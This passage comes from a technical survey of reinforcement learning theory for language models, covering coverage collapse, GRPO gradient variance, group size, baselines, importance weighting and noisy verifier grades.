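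In the theorem, the two best rewards are 1 and $1-3\varepsilon$, and the base model's coverage is 6. Before the policy can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and stay there, its coverage must first rise to order $e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}$, which takes a number of steps at least proportional to that value. At $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the probability of the best response falls below one in 10 billion, and training takes more than 50 billion steps. Best-of-N sampling from the same base model would find the best response in about six attempts. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, however, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. It implies a very large number of steps only when the two best rewards are nearly equal, such as 1 and 0.9997, and a policy that always gives the second-best response then loses only 0.0003 in reward.

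Penalizing divergence from the base model does not prevent the collapse. With penalty strength $\beta$, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. In the demonstration, reaching a reward of 0.99 requires a $\beta$ of about 0.04, because a much stronger penalty would leave the second response too likely. At that strength, the penalty adds only 0.19 to the effective reward of a response whose probability has fallen a hundredfold, and the gradient still multiplies this correction by the response's small probability.

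Huang and colleagues instead use a strong penalty and regularly reset the reference to the most recent policy. If the learner solves each round exactly, every reset multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales them, so after $t$ rounds

$$\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)/\beta},\qquad J^\star-J(\pi_t)\le\frac{\beta\log C_{\text{base}}}{t},$$

where $J^\star$ is the best possible reward. The best response now gains on every inferior one in every round. With the $\beta$ of 1.28 from the demonstration, about 30 rounds lead to the same policy as the optimum of the weak fixed penalty. Only the path differs. Each round is also easy to solve, because its target is so close to its starting point.

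| Method in the demonstration | Gradient steps to a reward of 0.99 |
|---|---|
| Fixed reference, weak penalty | 7,364 |
| Reference reset every 100 steps | 2,911 |
| Reference reset every 10 steps | 520 |

If each round comes close enough to its target, then on most prompts every policy in the sequence produces an optimal response at least half as often as the base model does. When policies and rewards are linear in $d$ known features of the whole response, and the features and rewards have a fixed scale, a version of PPO without clipping needs on the order of $C_{\text{base}}\,d/\varepsilon^3$ samples. This number grows linearly with coverage, as it does for best-of-N, but grows faster as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

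Some developers already train this way. Huang and colleagues point out that the Kimi models' training objective measures change from the current policy, which amounts to a reset, and that DeepSeek-R1's training periodically reset the reference. Others drop the penalty and rely on clipping, but it is not known whether clipping alone preserves coverage. The theory also requires each round to be solved accurately, whereas many training recipes use only one to four gradient steps per batch.

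### When sampling from the improving policy wins

*Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (Nishikawa and Suzuki, 2026) proves that, for a different kind of reward, a learner should not keep sampling from the base model, although coverage collapse might suggest that it should. The reward is a sum over levels, and each level counts only after the response has cleared the ones before it. In a proof, for example, one can see which transformation is right only after finding the right theorem to apply. Level $i$ contributes on the order of $i^{-\lambda}$ with $\lambda>1$, and the responses that reach it form a small region inside the region for level $i-1$. The learner may submit an unfinished response, in which case it receives the average reward of random completions of that response, plus noise.

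If all samples come from a fixed reference policy, few of them reach the deep levels. Suppose each level's region receives a thousandth as many samples as the one before. Of a million samples, about a thousand then carry information about the second level, and only about one carries information about the third. Reaching one more level takes a thousand times as many samples, so the shortfall in reward shrinks only with the logarithm of the sample size. Nishikawa and Suzuki prove that this can happen to any learner restricted to such data, however it processes the data.

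A learner that samples from its improving policy can move into each region as soon as it has found it. The size of the region then hardly matters, and the cost of a level depends on the strength of its signal. By the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$ rule, detecting a contribution of $i^{-\lambda}$ takes about $i^{2\lambda}$ samples, so clearing $k$ levels takes about $k^{2\lambda+1}$. The levels beyond $k$ are together worth about $k^{-(\lambda-1)}$. With $n$ samples, the shortfall is therefore of order

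$$n^{-(\lambda-1)/(2\lambda+1)}.$$

For a fixed number of prompts and a weak or absent penalty, this is the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors. With $\lambda=2$, ignoring constants, a million samples are enough to clear about 16 levels, and a billion are enough for about 63. Nishikawa and Suzuki attain the rate with an algorithm that repeatedly fits a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to the observed rewards and then samples from a policy that favours responses with high predicted rewards.

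### Which assumptions separate the results

These theorems reach different conclusions mainly because they assume different rewards and different ways of updating the policy.

| Result | Reward | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | Predictable from $d$ features | Gradings depend on $d$, generated responses on coverage |
| Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, final answers | Accept or reject, one correct response | $1/\mathcal Q_q(\varepsilon)$, at worst $A^H$ |
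| Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, process rewards | A verdict after every token | At most about $HA$ |
| Huang and colleagues, fixed reference | A close second-best response | The worst coverage reached during training |
| Huang and colleagues, with resets | Linear in $d$ features | The base model's coverage |
| Nishikawa and Suzuki | Graded and nested | The strength of each level's signal |

Foster and colleagues need few reward queries because the reward for even a poor response gives information about better ones. A verifier that accepts only one response provides no such information. Writing every such reward as a linear function would require as many features $d$ as there are responses, so $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ would be enormous too.

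For their nested reward, Nishikawa and Suzuki assume that the best region at each level always contains the best response overall, so a policy that concentrates there cannot exclude that response. In the bandit of Huang and colleagues, the most accessible improvement does not lead to the best response. Nishikawa and Suzuki's algorithm also computes each new policy from estimated rewards instead of following the gradient of the expected reward, so a response with a high predicted reward regains probability even if it was rare. On-policy sampling is thus valuable when partial success leads toward the best response and the update restores probability to good responses that have become rare.

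With accept-or-reject (0/1) rewards, the expected reward on a single prompt is the probability of an optimal response, so coverage on that prompt can't collapse while its expected reward rises. Coverage could still get worse on some prompts while the average over all of them improves, because the prompts share parameters, but the theorem does not address this case. It applies more directly to graded rewards, such as the fraction of tests a program passes.

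Real networks differ from these models, mostly in ways that make the worst cases less likely. A mathematics problem has many acceptable solutions, not one exact string of tokens, so even a weak model's chance of success is far above $A^{-H}$. Most of these theorems also assume that the features stay fixed during training. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that the later training of large networks behaves roughly this way. If training does change the features, practice on easy prompts could make hard ones solvable, and estimates based on the base model's coverage of the hard prompts would overstate the number of samples needed. Experiments that vary the base model and pass@k studies can test how much of this transfer occurs.

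The dependence on initial success has some support outside these models. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also found it in puzzle experiments with tiny networks whose features were not frozen.

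## Theory and measurement of error in the estimated gradient

Even when a base model has good coverage, each update uses a gradient for billions of parameters estimated from a few hundred graded responses. The error in this estimate depends on how the training program divides the responses among prompts, which baseline it subtracts from the rewards and how old the responses are.

### An average over pairs

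A *U-statistic* is the average of a function over all pairs, triples or larger subsets of a given size in a sample. The sample variance is an example, because it equals the average of half the squared difference over all pairs. For the numbers 1, 3 and 8, the three values are 2, 24.5 and 12.5, and their average is 13. The usual formula with $n-1$ gives the same result.

Zhou and colleagues prove that GRPO's gradient has this form. They analyse the version that uses the mean of the other responses' rewards as the baseline and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For one prompt, with scores $s_i$ and rewards $r_i$,

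$$\hat g=\binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(s_i-s_j)(r_i-r_j).$$

A group with two correct and six incorrect responses has 28 pairs. Sixteen of them have equal rewards and contribute nothing, and each of the other 12 pushes the policy toward its correct response and away from its incorrect one. In the earlier one-parameter toy policy, $s_i-s_j=r_i-r_j$, so the estimated gradient equals the sample variance of the rewards.

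Because the estimate has this form, Zhou and colleagues can apply Hoeffding's 1948 decomposition, which splits the estimate into the true gradient and two uncorrelated errors. The first error would remain even if the baseline were the prompt's true success probability, and its mean square shrinks as $1/G$. The second comes from estimating the baseline, and its mean square shrinks as $1/G^2$. In the toy policy at $p=0.25$, estimating the baseline adds 21% to the mean squared error for a group of 8 and 2.4% for a group of 64.

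Zhou and colleagues checked this on 500 arithmetic problems with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. The group baseline came close to the true success probability at $G=8$ and nearly matched it at 32 and 64. They also prove that, for large groups, no other baseline that depends only on the prompt does better. The proof assumes that, given the prompt, the squared length of the score is uncorrelated with the reward.

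### Dividing a fixed budget

An update uses $B$ prompts with $G$ responses each. Gong and colleagues refine the result of Zhou and colleagues into an exact formula for the mean squared error:

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}.$$

The constant $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient varies from prompt to prompt. Only more prompts can reduce the error from this variation. The constant $c_2$ measures the noise from sampling responses when the baseline is perfect, and $c_3$ measures the extra noise from estimating the baseline. $c_3$ equals the average of the squared score length times the reward variance, plus the average squared length of a prompt's gradient.

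With a budget of $N=BG$ responses, substituting $B=N/G$ gives

$$N\cdot\text{MSE}=c_1G+c_2+\frac{c_3}{G-1}.$$

The derivative with respect to $G$ is $c_1-c_3/(G-1)^2$, which is zero at

$$G^*=1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}.$$

For $c_1=1$, $c_2=4$ and $c_3=49$, the best group size is 8. With 512 responses, the formula gives:

| Group size | Prompts | Between prompts | Sampling responses | Estimating the baseline | Total error |
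|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 0.0039 | 0.0078 | 0.0957 | 0.107 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.0156 | 0.0078 | 0.0137 | 0.037 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.1250 | 0.0078 | 0.0015 | 0.134 |

Choosing a moderately wrong group size does little harm. A group size of 4 raises the error by 28% and one of 16 raises it by 22%, so it is slightly better to choose a group that is too large than one that is too small.

Gong and colleagues estimated the ratios from large samples partway through training, using only the last four of the network's 28 layers. In all five tasks, $c_2$ was about as large as $c_3$, unlike in the example. The last three columns follow from their ratios and the formula.

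| Task | $c_3/c_1$ | Best group size | Extra error at $G=8$ | Extra error at $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 7 | 3.6 | 20% | 420% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28 | 6.3 | 1% | 134% |
| Prime factorisation | 41 | 7.4 | Under 1% | 87% |
| GSM8K, grade-school problems | 291 | 18 | 4% | 10% |
| DAPO-Math-17k, competition problems | 507 | 24 | 6% | 4% |

Any group size from 8 to 64 should work about equally well on the two standard mathematics datasets, because the noise from sampling responses dominates and doesn't depend on $G$. The training results are consistent with the theory. On base conversion, Gong and colleagues measured a final accuracy of 70.2% with groups of 4 and 61.0% with groups of 64. On GSM8K, all six fixed group sizes from 2 to 64 ended between 78.7% and 79.3%. Zhou and colleagues also trained on GSM8K, with five runs per group size. Groups of 32 did best at almost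 every checkpoint, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

A smaller gradient error should improve the final policy, though the guarantee needs strong assumptions. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with a constant learning rate $\beta$, the expected shortfall from the best policy after $n$ updates is at most

$$(1-2\mu\beta+L\mu\beta^2)^n\,\Delta_0+\frac{L\beta M}{2\mu(2-L\beta)}.$$

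Here $\Delta_0$ is the initial shortfall, $M$ is the largest mean squared error of the estimated gradient, and $L$ limits how fast the true gradient changes. The contribution of the initial shortfall shrinks geometrically, but the noise adds a term proportional to $M$ that does not shrink with more steps. The constant $\mu$ must satisfy $\|\nabla J\|^2\ge2\mu\Delta$ for every policy with shortfall $\Delta$, so the gradient cannot be small while the shortfall is large. Coverage collapse violates this condition for any useful value of $\mu$.

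### Why removing bias can hurt

Nobody knows $c_1$ and $c_3$ in advance, so Gong and colleagues estimate them during training from a pilot sample of $b$ prompts with $g$ responses each. The obvious estimate of $c_1$ is the variance of the estimated gradients across prompts. This estimate is too high on average by $c_2/g+c_3/(g(g-1))$, because each prompt's gradient is noisy. In the example with $g=8$, the estimate averages 2.375 instead of 1. If $c_3$ is known, using 2.375 for $c_1$ in the formula gives a group size of about 5.5, which raises the gradient error by 7%.

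Subtracting the bias makes the estimate of $c_1$ correct on average, but $c_1$ is in the denominator of the ratio, and the bias had kept that denominator away from zero. If sampling noise pushes the corrected estimate down to 0.04, the formula gives a group size of 36 and the gradient error more than doubles. If the estimate is zero or negative, the rule chooses the largest group size allowed.

Their *pessimistic* estimator removes the bias and then penalizes group sizes whose estimated error is uncertain. A simplified version is

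$$\hat G=1+\sqrt{\frac{\tilde c_3+k\,\mathrm{se}(\tilde c_3)}{\max(\tilde c_1,0)+k\,\mathrm{se}(\tilde c_1)}},$$

where $\tilde c_1$ and $\tilde c_3$ are the corrected estimates and se is the standard error. For an estimate of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.5, and with $k=1.28$ and $c_3$ known, this gives about 9.5 instead of 36. In tests with 30 combinations of $b$ and $g$, the pessimistic estimator had a lower average gradient error than both alternatives in 27.

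The training gains were small.

| Training task | Pessimistic rule | Best fixed size | Worst fixed size | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three synthetic tasks and GSM8K, 1.5B model | 64.4% | 63.7% ($G=4$) | 58.0% ($G=64$) | 5 |
| Competition mathematics, 8B model, ten benchmarks | 45.1% | 44.5% ($G=64$) | 40.8% ($G=4$) | 1 |
| Code, 1.3B model, three benchmarks | 38.1% | 37.6% ($G=16$) | 37.0% ($G=8$) | 1 |

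In the 8B experiment, groups of 16, 32 and 64 scored 44.2%, 41.4% and 44.5%. The formula can't produce a dip at the middle size, so single runs probably vary by more than the 0.7 points separating the pessimistic rule from the best fixed size. The rule also spent 7% to 10% of the training time on pilot samples, which a fixed size doesn't require. The rule is most useful for avoiding a bad group size on an unfamiliar task.

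### Biases built into common formulas

Including a response's own reward in the group average does no harm as long as every prompt has the same group size. If some prompts get 2 responses and others 16, their gradients shrink to 1/2 and 15/16 of their full size, so the update gives more weight to the prompts with larger groups.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to the hardest and easiest prompts, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) also derives for large groups. The effect is much weaker in small groups. In a group of 8, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.331, so the division multiplies a group's gradient by at most 3.02, compared with 2 for an evenly split group. In the toy policy, the extra weight for a prompt that the policy solves once in a hundred tries falls from a factor of 5 to about 1.4.

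The effect on a single response can still be large. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that the only correct response in a group of 16 gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}\approx3.87$, while a correct response in an evenly split group gets 1. If the rare success was a lucky guess, training reinforces it as strongly as it would a correctly reasoned answer.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether to keep the division. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K did better with it after 300 updates, by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, though the gap later narrowed. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) leaves the division out and cites a large-scale study that found no benefit from it. With 0/1 rewards, the division also at least doubles the size of each group's gradient,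 so a comparison at a single learning rate may not separate the effect of weighting prompts differently from the effect of taking larger steps.

The treatment of length is a separate choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes three divisors. Take a correct response of 100 tokens with advantage $+1$ and an incorrect one of 400 tokens with advantage $-1$:

| Divisor | Weight per token, correct | Weight per token, incorrect | Total weights |
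|---|---|---|---|
| The response's own length (GRPO) | 0.01 | −0.0025 | +1 and −1 |
| All tokens in the group (DAPO, a GRPO variant) | 0.002 | −0.002 | +0.2 and −0.8 |
| A fixed maximum, here 1,000 (Dr. GRPO) | 0.001 | −0.001 | +0.1 and −0.4 |

The score of a response is the sum of its token scores, so only a fixed divisor preserves the direction of the gradient on average. DAPO uses the same divisor for all tokens in a group, but this gives less weight to groups with long responses. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) objects that DAPO's rule lets the longer side dominate, as the incorrect response does here. But that imbalance is correct for the gradient of the success probability, which GRPO's equal totals distort. However, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that removing GRPO's divisions increases the variance of the gradient.

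Papers differ on the size of the length effect. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that GRPO's averaging made Qwen3-1.7B-Base's incorrect responses markedly longer than its correct ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as minor in GRPO, where positive and negative contributions usually balance, and more serious in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses.

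### Groups without signal

For a prompt with success probability $p$, all rewards in a group are equal, leaving no signal, with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

With $G=8$, the chance that all responses get the same reward is 10% for $p=0.25$ and 92% for $p=0.01$. For a 90% chance of mixed rewards, a group needs about 8 responses when $p=0.25$ and 229 when $p=0.01$. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) argues for varying the group size across prompts because eight responses can be too few for a hard prompt and more than an easier one needs.

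Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, measured how often groups provide no signal, using 37,970 mathematics problems. Qwen3-1.7B attempted each problem eight times, failing every time on 34.3% of the problems and succeeding every time on 17.1%. During ordinary training, the share of groups without signal was 62% for groups of 4, 48% for 8, 37% for 16 and 31% for 32. This share falls slowly as groups get larger because most groups without signal come from prompts that the model almost never or almost always solves.

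DAPO discards groups without signal and keeps generating until the batch is full. The discarded groups would have contributed zero gradient, so filtering divides the expected gradient by the share of groups kept and leaves its direction unchanged. If half are kept, the expected update is twice as large and averages over twice as many generated groups, much like a run with double the batch size and double the learning rate.

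*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that advantage estimates are biased within the surviving groups, which contain both correct and incorrect responses. At $p=0.01$ and $G=8$, such a group has at least one success, so its average reward is at least 0.125 and a correct response gets an advantage of at most 0.875. With the true success probability as the baseline, it would get 0.99. The paper proves that, in these groups, the estimated advantages are too small for correct responses to hard prompts and the penalties are too small for incorrect responses to easy prompts.

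This bias is in the advantages, not in the average update. Yang and colleagues state that the group mean is unbiased over all groups. Correct responses also make up 13% of responses in mixed groups instead of 1%, which more than offsets their lower weight. Their remedy, which adjusts the weights by difficulty, improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. It may work by emphasizing hard prompts, as division by the standard deviation does, rather than by correcting the gradient.

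Unequal allocation can change the objective much more. Koyluoglu describes Reinforce-Ada, which samples a prompt until it has enough correct and incorrect responses, up to a cap, and then trains on a balanced selection. If every group is half correct, the average update for a prompt is proportional to

$$\frac{\nabla p}{p}+\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}=\nabla\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Training then optimizes the log-odds of success instead of the success probability. A prompt with $p=0.01$ gets about 25 times the weight of one with $p=0.5$ and also needs many more responses.

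Koyluoglu's own method predicts which prompts will give mixed groups before it generates anything. It sorts prompts into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right, tracks how much the rewards currently vary in each bin, and usually picks prompts from the bins where they vary most. It occasionally revisits the other bins in case the model has improved. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) supports this preference with an approximate proof that GRPO's gradient is largest at a success rate of one half. Selecting prompts this way changes the training objective, because medium-difficulty prompts appear more often.

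The table compares these approaches for 8 prompts and 8 responses per update. Each score averages two runs, and the untrained model scored 37.5%.

| Selection of prompts | Accuracy | Groups without signal in training | Responses generated per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 40.2% | 46% | 64 |
| Remove prompts solved 0 or 8 times out of 8 | 41.2% | 18% | 64 |
| Predict from bins | 42.3% | 11% | 64 |
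| DAPO, discard after generating | 42.5% | 0% | 137 |

The last column excludes the responses used to sort the prompts. Sorting took eight attempts at each of 37,970 prompts, or about 304,000 responses, while the 250 training updates used 16,000. Sorting is worthwhile when many runs use the results, as they did in this study, but for a single run DAPO would have needed far fewer responses.

The share of groups without signal is also a poor guide to the gain in accuracy. Koyluoglu tried ten combinations of prompts and responses per update, with the learning rate tuned for each method. Prediction removed at least 55% of the groups without signal in all ten but improved accuracy in only seven, and the share it removed did not correlate with the gain. The gain correlated strongly with the variety of difficulty within an update ($r=0.88$). But when Koyluoglu raised the variety directly, accuracy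 rose much less than the correlation suggested, so variety may not be the cause.

### Choosing a baseline

A worse baseline increases the variance of the gradient. Zeng and colleagues use a standard simplification that ignores differences in the length of the score. The quantity to minimize is then

$$\mathbb E\big[(r-b)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(r)+\mathbb E\big[(b-\mu)^2\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the prompt's true success probability and $b$ the baseline. No baseline can reduce the first term.

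With few responses per prompt, the group average is a noisy estimate of $\mu$. The average over the whole batch has little noise but ignores differences between prompts. Zeng and colleagues combine the two in a *shrinkage baseline*:

$$b=(1-\lambda)\,\bar r_{\text{prompt}}+\lambda\,\bar r_{\text{batch}},\qquad \lambda\approx\frac{v}{v+s}.$$

Here $v$ is the average error variance of the group averages and $s$ is the variance of the true success probabilities across prompts. The prompt average leaves out the response's own reward, and the batch average leaves out the prompt, so the gradient stays unbiased. The idea comes from Stein and James's result on estimating many averages at once.

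Suppose the reward variance within a prompt averages 0.15 and the success probabilities have variance 0.05. For a large batch, the two terms above add up to:

| Baseline | 2 responses | 4 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the prompt's other rewards | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.171 |
| Batch average | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Shrinkage | 0.188 | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| True success probability | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

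Zeng and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with six baselines and five runs each. Batch averages did relatively well with 2 responses per prompt, and prompt averages with 8. Shrinkage had the highest accuracy in every case, with 55.2%, 57.3% and 58.9% for 2, 4 and 8 responses, against 54.8%, 56.5% and 58.3% for the best alternative. In four other training runs, it reduced the measured gradient variance by 11% to 67%. The improvement in accuracy is small, but the method needs no extra responses and no second network.

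In the example with 4 responses, the shrinkage estimate of $\mu$ has a mean squared error of only 0.025. A learned value function in PPO that predicts one number per prompt would need a lower error to justify its memory and computation.

A value network can also estimate the chance of success partway through a response, which an average over finished responses can't. Suppose a good step raises that chance from 0.5 to 0.9, but the response later fails. Every group baseline penalizes the good step with the rest of the response, whereas the change in value would credit it with $+0.4$. But accurate values are hard to learn. As mentioned earlier, value networks trained on outcomes have given nearly constant predictions for early steps. Such errors can't bias the gradient if the network serves only as a baseline, but if its prediction after a step replaces the final reward, they enter the update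 and recur whenever similar text appears.

Extra rollouts from the middle of a response avoid this bias, because the share of continuations that succeed is an unbiased estimate of the value. But these estimates are noisy. With 8 continuations before a step and 8 after it, the estimated change in value has a standard error of about 0.25 when the chance of success is near one half. If the step changes that chance by 0.05, it takes about 200 continuations on each side to make the standard error as small as the change. Averaging over many responses also reduces the noise, but 8 continuations at each of ten evenly spaced points in a response use about as many tokens as 40 full responses. The extra rollouts are therefore worthwhile only if much of the noise comes from what happens later in the response.

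### Responses from an older policy

When a program makes several updates from one batch, or generates new responses while training continues, the responses come from an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. To correct for this, the program can multiply each response's contribution by its *importance weight*, the ratio of its new to its old probability:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

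This removes the bias, provided the old policy could have produced any output the new one can. The average weight is 1, but the variance depends on the *second moment*, the average of $w^2$. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) points out that the shift between policies compounds over tokens. If the $\rho_t$ are independent and each has a second moment of 1.001, each has a standard deviation of only about 3%, but the second moment of their product over $T$ tokens is $1.001^T$.

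| Response length | Second moment of the weight | Fresh responses equivalent to a million stale ones |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.1 | About 900,000 |
| 1,000 tokens | 2.7 | About 370,000 |
| 10,000 tokens | About 22,000 | About 46 |

The last column is the *effective sample size*, which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) uses to detect when a few responses dominate an update. For a response of 10,000 tokens, the weight is approximately log-normal. A typical response has a weight of about 0.007, and the average is 1 only because rare responses have very large weights.

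Clipping reduces this variance but adds bias. In the same example, capping the weight at 10 cuts the second moment from 22,000 to about 1.7 and the average weight from 1 to 0.3. The responses that lose weight are those whose probability has risen by the largest factor under the new policy, so clipping does not shrink all the weights equally.

PPO and GRPO avoid the product. They multiply each token's contribution by its own ratio $\rho_t$ and maximize

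$$\min\big(\rho_tA,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

for advantage $A$. Using single-token ratios already introduces some bias, because it ignores how the change of policy affects the rest of the response. Clipping adds more. With $\epsilon=0.2$ and a positive advantage, a token stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%. A token that started at 50% can go to 60% before this happens, but one that started at 1% can reach only 1.2%. DAPO sets different limits for increases and decreases, as *EPIC* (2026) notes in its comparison of these methods. Clipping bias is also one proposed explanation for experiments in which random rewards raised test scores.

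*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) derives the bias for a simpler estimator that clips the ratio of new to old probability but never drops a token. If a token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.05, its weight should be 0.05. Clipping the ratio at 1.2 reduces that weight to 0.012, about a quarter of the correct value.

Other methods keep more of the product. GSPO takes the geometric mean of the ratios, $w^{1/T}$, which turns a weight of 2.7 over 1,000 tokens into 1.001. *VESPO* (2026) shows that this introduces a length-dependent bias. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) instead weights each token by the product of the ratios up to that point. The variance of this product grows along the response, so a fixed range from 0.5 to 5 clipped almost none of the early tokens but up to 20% of the late ones. A range that widened with position gave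 better results on all benchmarks tested.

A program can also omit the ratios. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) shows that this removes the variance they cause but adds a bias that grows with the mismatch between the two policies. The bias is zero for fresh responses, so the choice among these corrections matters most when a program reuses a batch many times or lets generation fall far behind training.

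## Theory of learning from rewards that are sometimes wrong

Better baselines and group sizes reduce noise in the gradient, but the gradient is still computed from the verifier's grades, including the wrong ones. The harm from wrong grades depends on how they arise.

In *random misgrading*, the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. A *systematic error* depends on some other feature of the response, as when a verifier rejects every answer written as a fraction. In *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) stress this distinction because a policy can learn to exploit or avoid systematic errors during training, while random errors have no pattern to learn. *Estimation error* affects reward models, which are networks that developers fit to a limited number of judgements.

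### Random misgrading shrinks the signal

Let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and let $\tilde r$ be the verifier's grade. If $\rho_+$ is the false positive rate and $\rho_-$ the false negative rate, then

$$\mathbb E[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho_+(1-r^*)+(1-\rho_-)\,r^*=\rho_++J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\rho_+-\rho_-.$$

The constant $\rho_+$ is the same for every response, so it drops out of the expected gradient, just as a baseline does. What remains is $J$ times the gradient for perfect grades. This factor is *Youden's index*, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. (Below, $J$ without an argument always means this index, and $J(\pi)$ still means a policy's expected reward.)

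Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 20% of incorrect ones, and one response in ten is correct. Of all responses, 9% are correct and accepted, and 18% are incorrect and accepted. Two thirds of the rewarded responses are therefore wrong. The average grade is 0.27, which gives these expected advantages:

| Response | Share of responses | Advantage with this verifier | Advantage with a perfect verifier |
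|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 0.90 − 0.27 = +0.63 | +0.90 |
| Incorrect | 90% | 0.20 − 0.27 = −0.07 | −0.10 |

Both advantages are 0.7 times their correct size, so the expected update has the correct direction. Training rewards many incorrect responses, but it penalizes four times as many incorrect responses as it rewards.

Grading errors make the gradient estimate noisier. The variance of the grades rises from 0.09 to 0.197, while the signal shrinks to 0.7 of its size. Ignoring differences in the length of the score vector, the learner needs $0.197/(0.7^2\cdot0.09)\approx4.5$ times as many responses to estimate the gradient as precisely as with correct grades.

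An average over prompts can also hide prompts with a negative $J$. In the wind-speed problem described earlier, the label was 12.8 instead of 12.7. The verifier rejected every response that gave 12.7 and accepted about 15% of the others, so $J$ was about −0.15 on that prompt.

### The dynamics of learning from noisy grades

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow the probability $p$ of a correct response through GRPO training. In the simplest version of their model, a policy has one parameter and can write either a correct or an incorrect response. GRPO divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the grades, so the expected advantages of the two responses differ by $J/\sigma$. The parameter then moves at a rate of $p(1-p)J/\sigma$, and each unit of movement changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$. With learning rate $\eta$,

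$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2,\qquad \sigma(p)^2=q(1-q),\quad q=\rho_++Jp.$$

Everything except $J$ is positive for $0<p<1$. If $J>0$, the policy improves until it is always correct. If $J=0$, it drifts without direction, and if $J<0$, it loses whatever ability it had.

False negatives slow the last stage of training. If the verifier has none, the grades of a nearly perfect policy hardly vary, so GRPO's division by their standard deviation magnifies the remaining signal, and the error rate falls as $4/(\eta^2Jt^2)$. With false negatives, the standard deviation levels off at $\sqrt{\rho_-(1-\rho_-)}$, and the error rate falls only in proportion to $1/t$.

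Rad and colleagues also extend the model to cover several kinds of correct solution. When $J>0$, the kind that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others, so accuracy can rise while the variety of solutions falls.

They tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. Unit tests graded each response, and the training code then flipped grades at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 updates. The table gives accuracy on 594 other problems, of which the base model solved about 12.8%. The last column gives the two-class model's result for groups of eight and a prompt with the same success rate.

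| False positive rate | False negative rate | $J$ | Accuracy | Gain, relative to clean grades | Predicted initial speed, relative to clean grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% | −1.58 | −0.08 |

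The change of direction at $J=0$ is clear, and the order matches the prediction. But the collapse at $J=-0.1$ was far faster than the model predicts. Rad and colleagues suggest that this happened because responses became longer and hit the token limit. These responses receive a reward of zero, which adds false negatives and lowers $J$ further.

At $J=0.3$, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The difference is only 1.4 percentage points, or about eight problems, but it contradicts the view that $J$ alone determines the speed of learning. Rad and colleagues connect it to the late convergence rates, but those rates are better for the verifier without false negatives, which did worse here.

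The standard deviation in the equation gives a better explanation, because when most responses are wrong, false positives make the grades vary much more than false negatives do. At $p=0.128$, the standard deviation is 0.44 for the verifier with false positives and 0.19 for the one with false negatives. In large groups, learning would therefore start 2.3 times as fast with false negatives. False positives also make the gradient noisier, so estimating it to the same precision takes about five times as many responses. The advantage reverses once the policy solves a prompt more than half the time. By symmetry, the equation gives both verifiers the same total time to go from 12.8% to 87.2%.

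### Whether more training closes the gap

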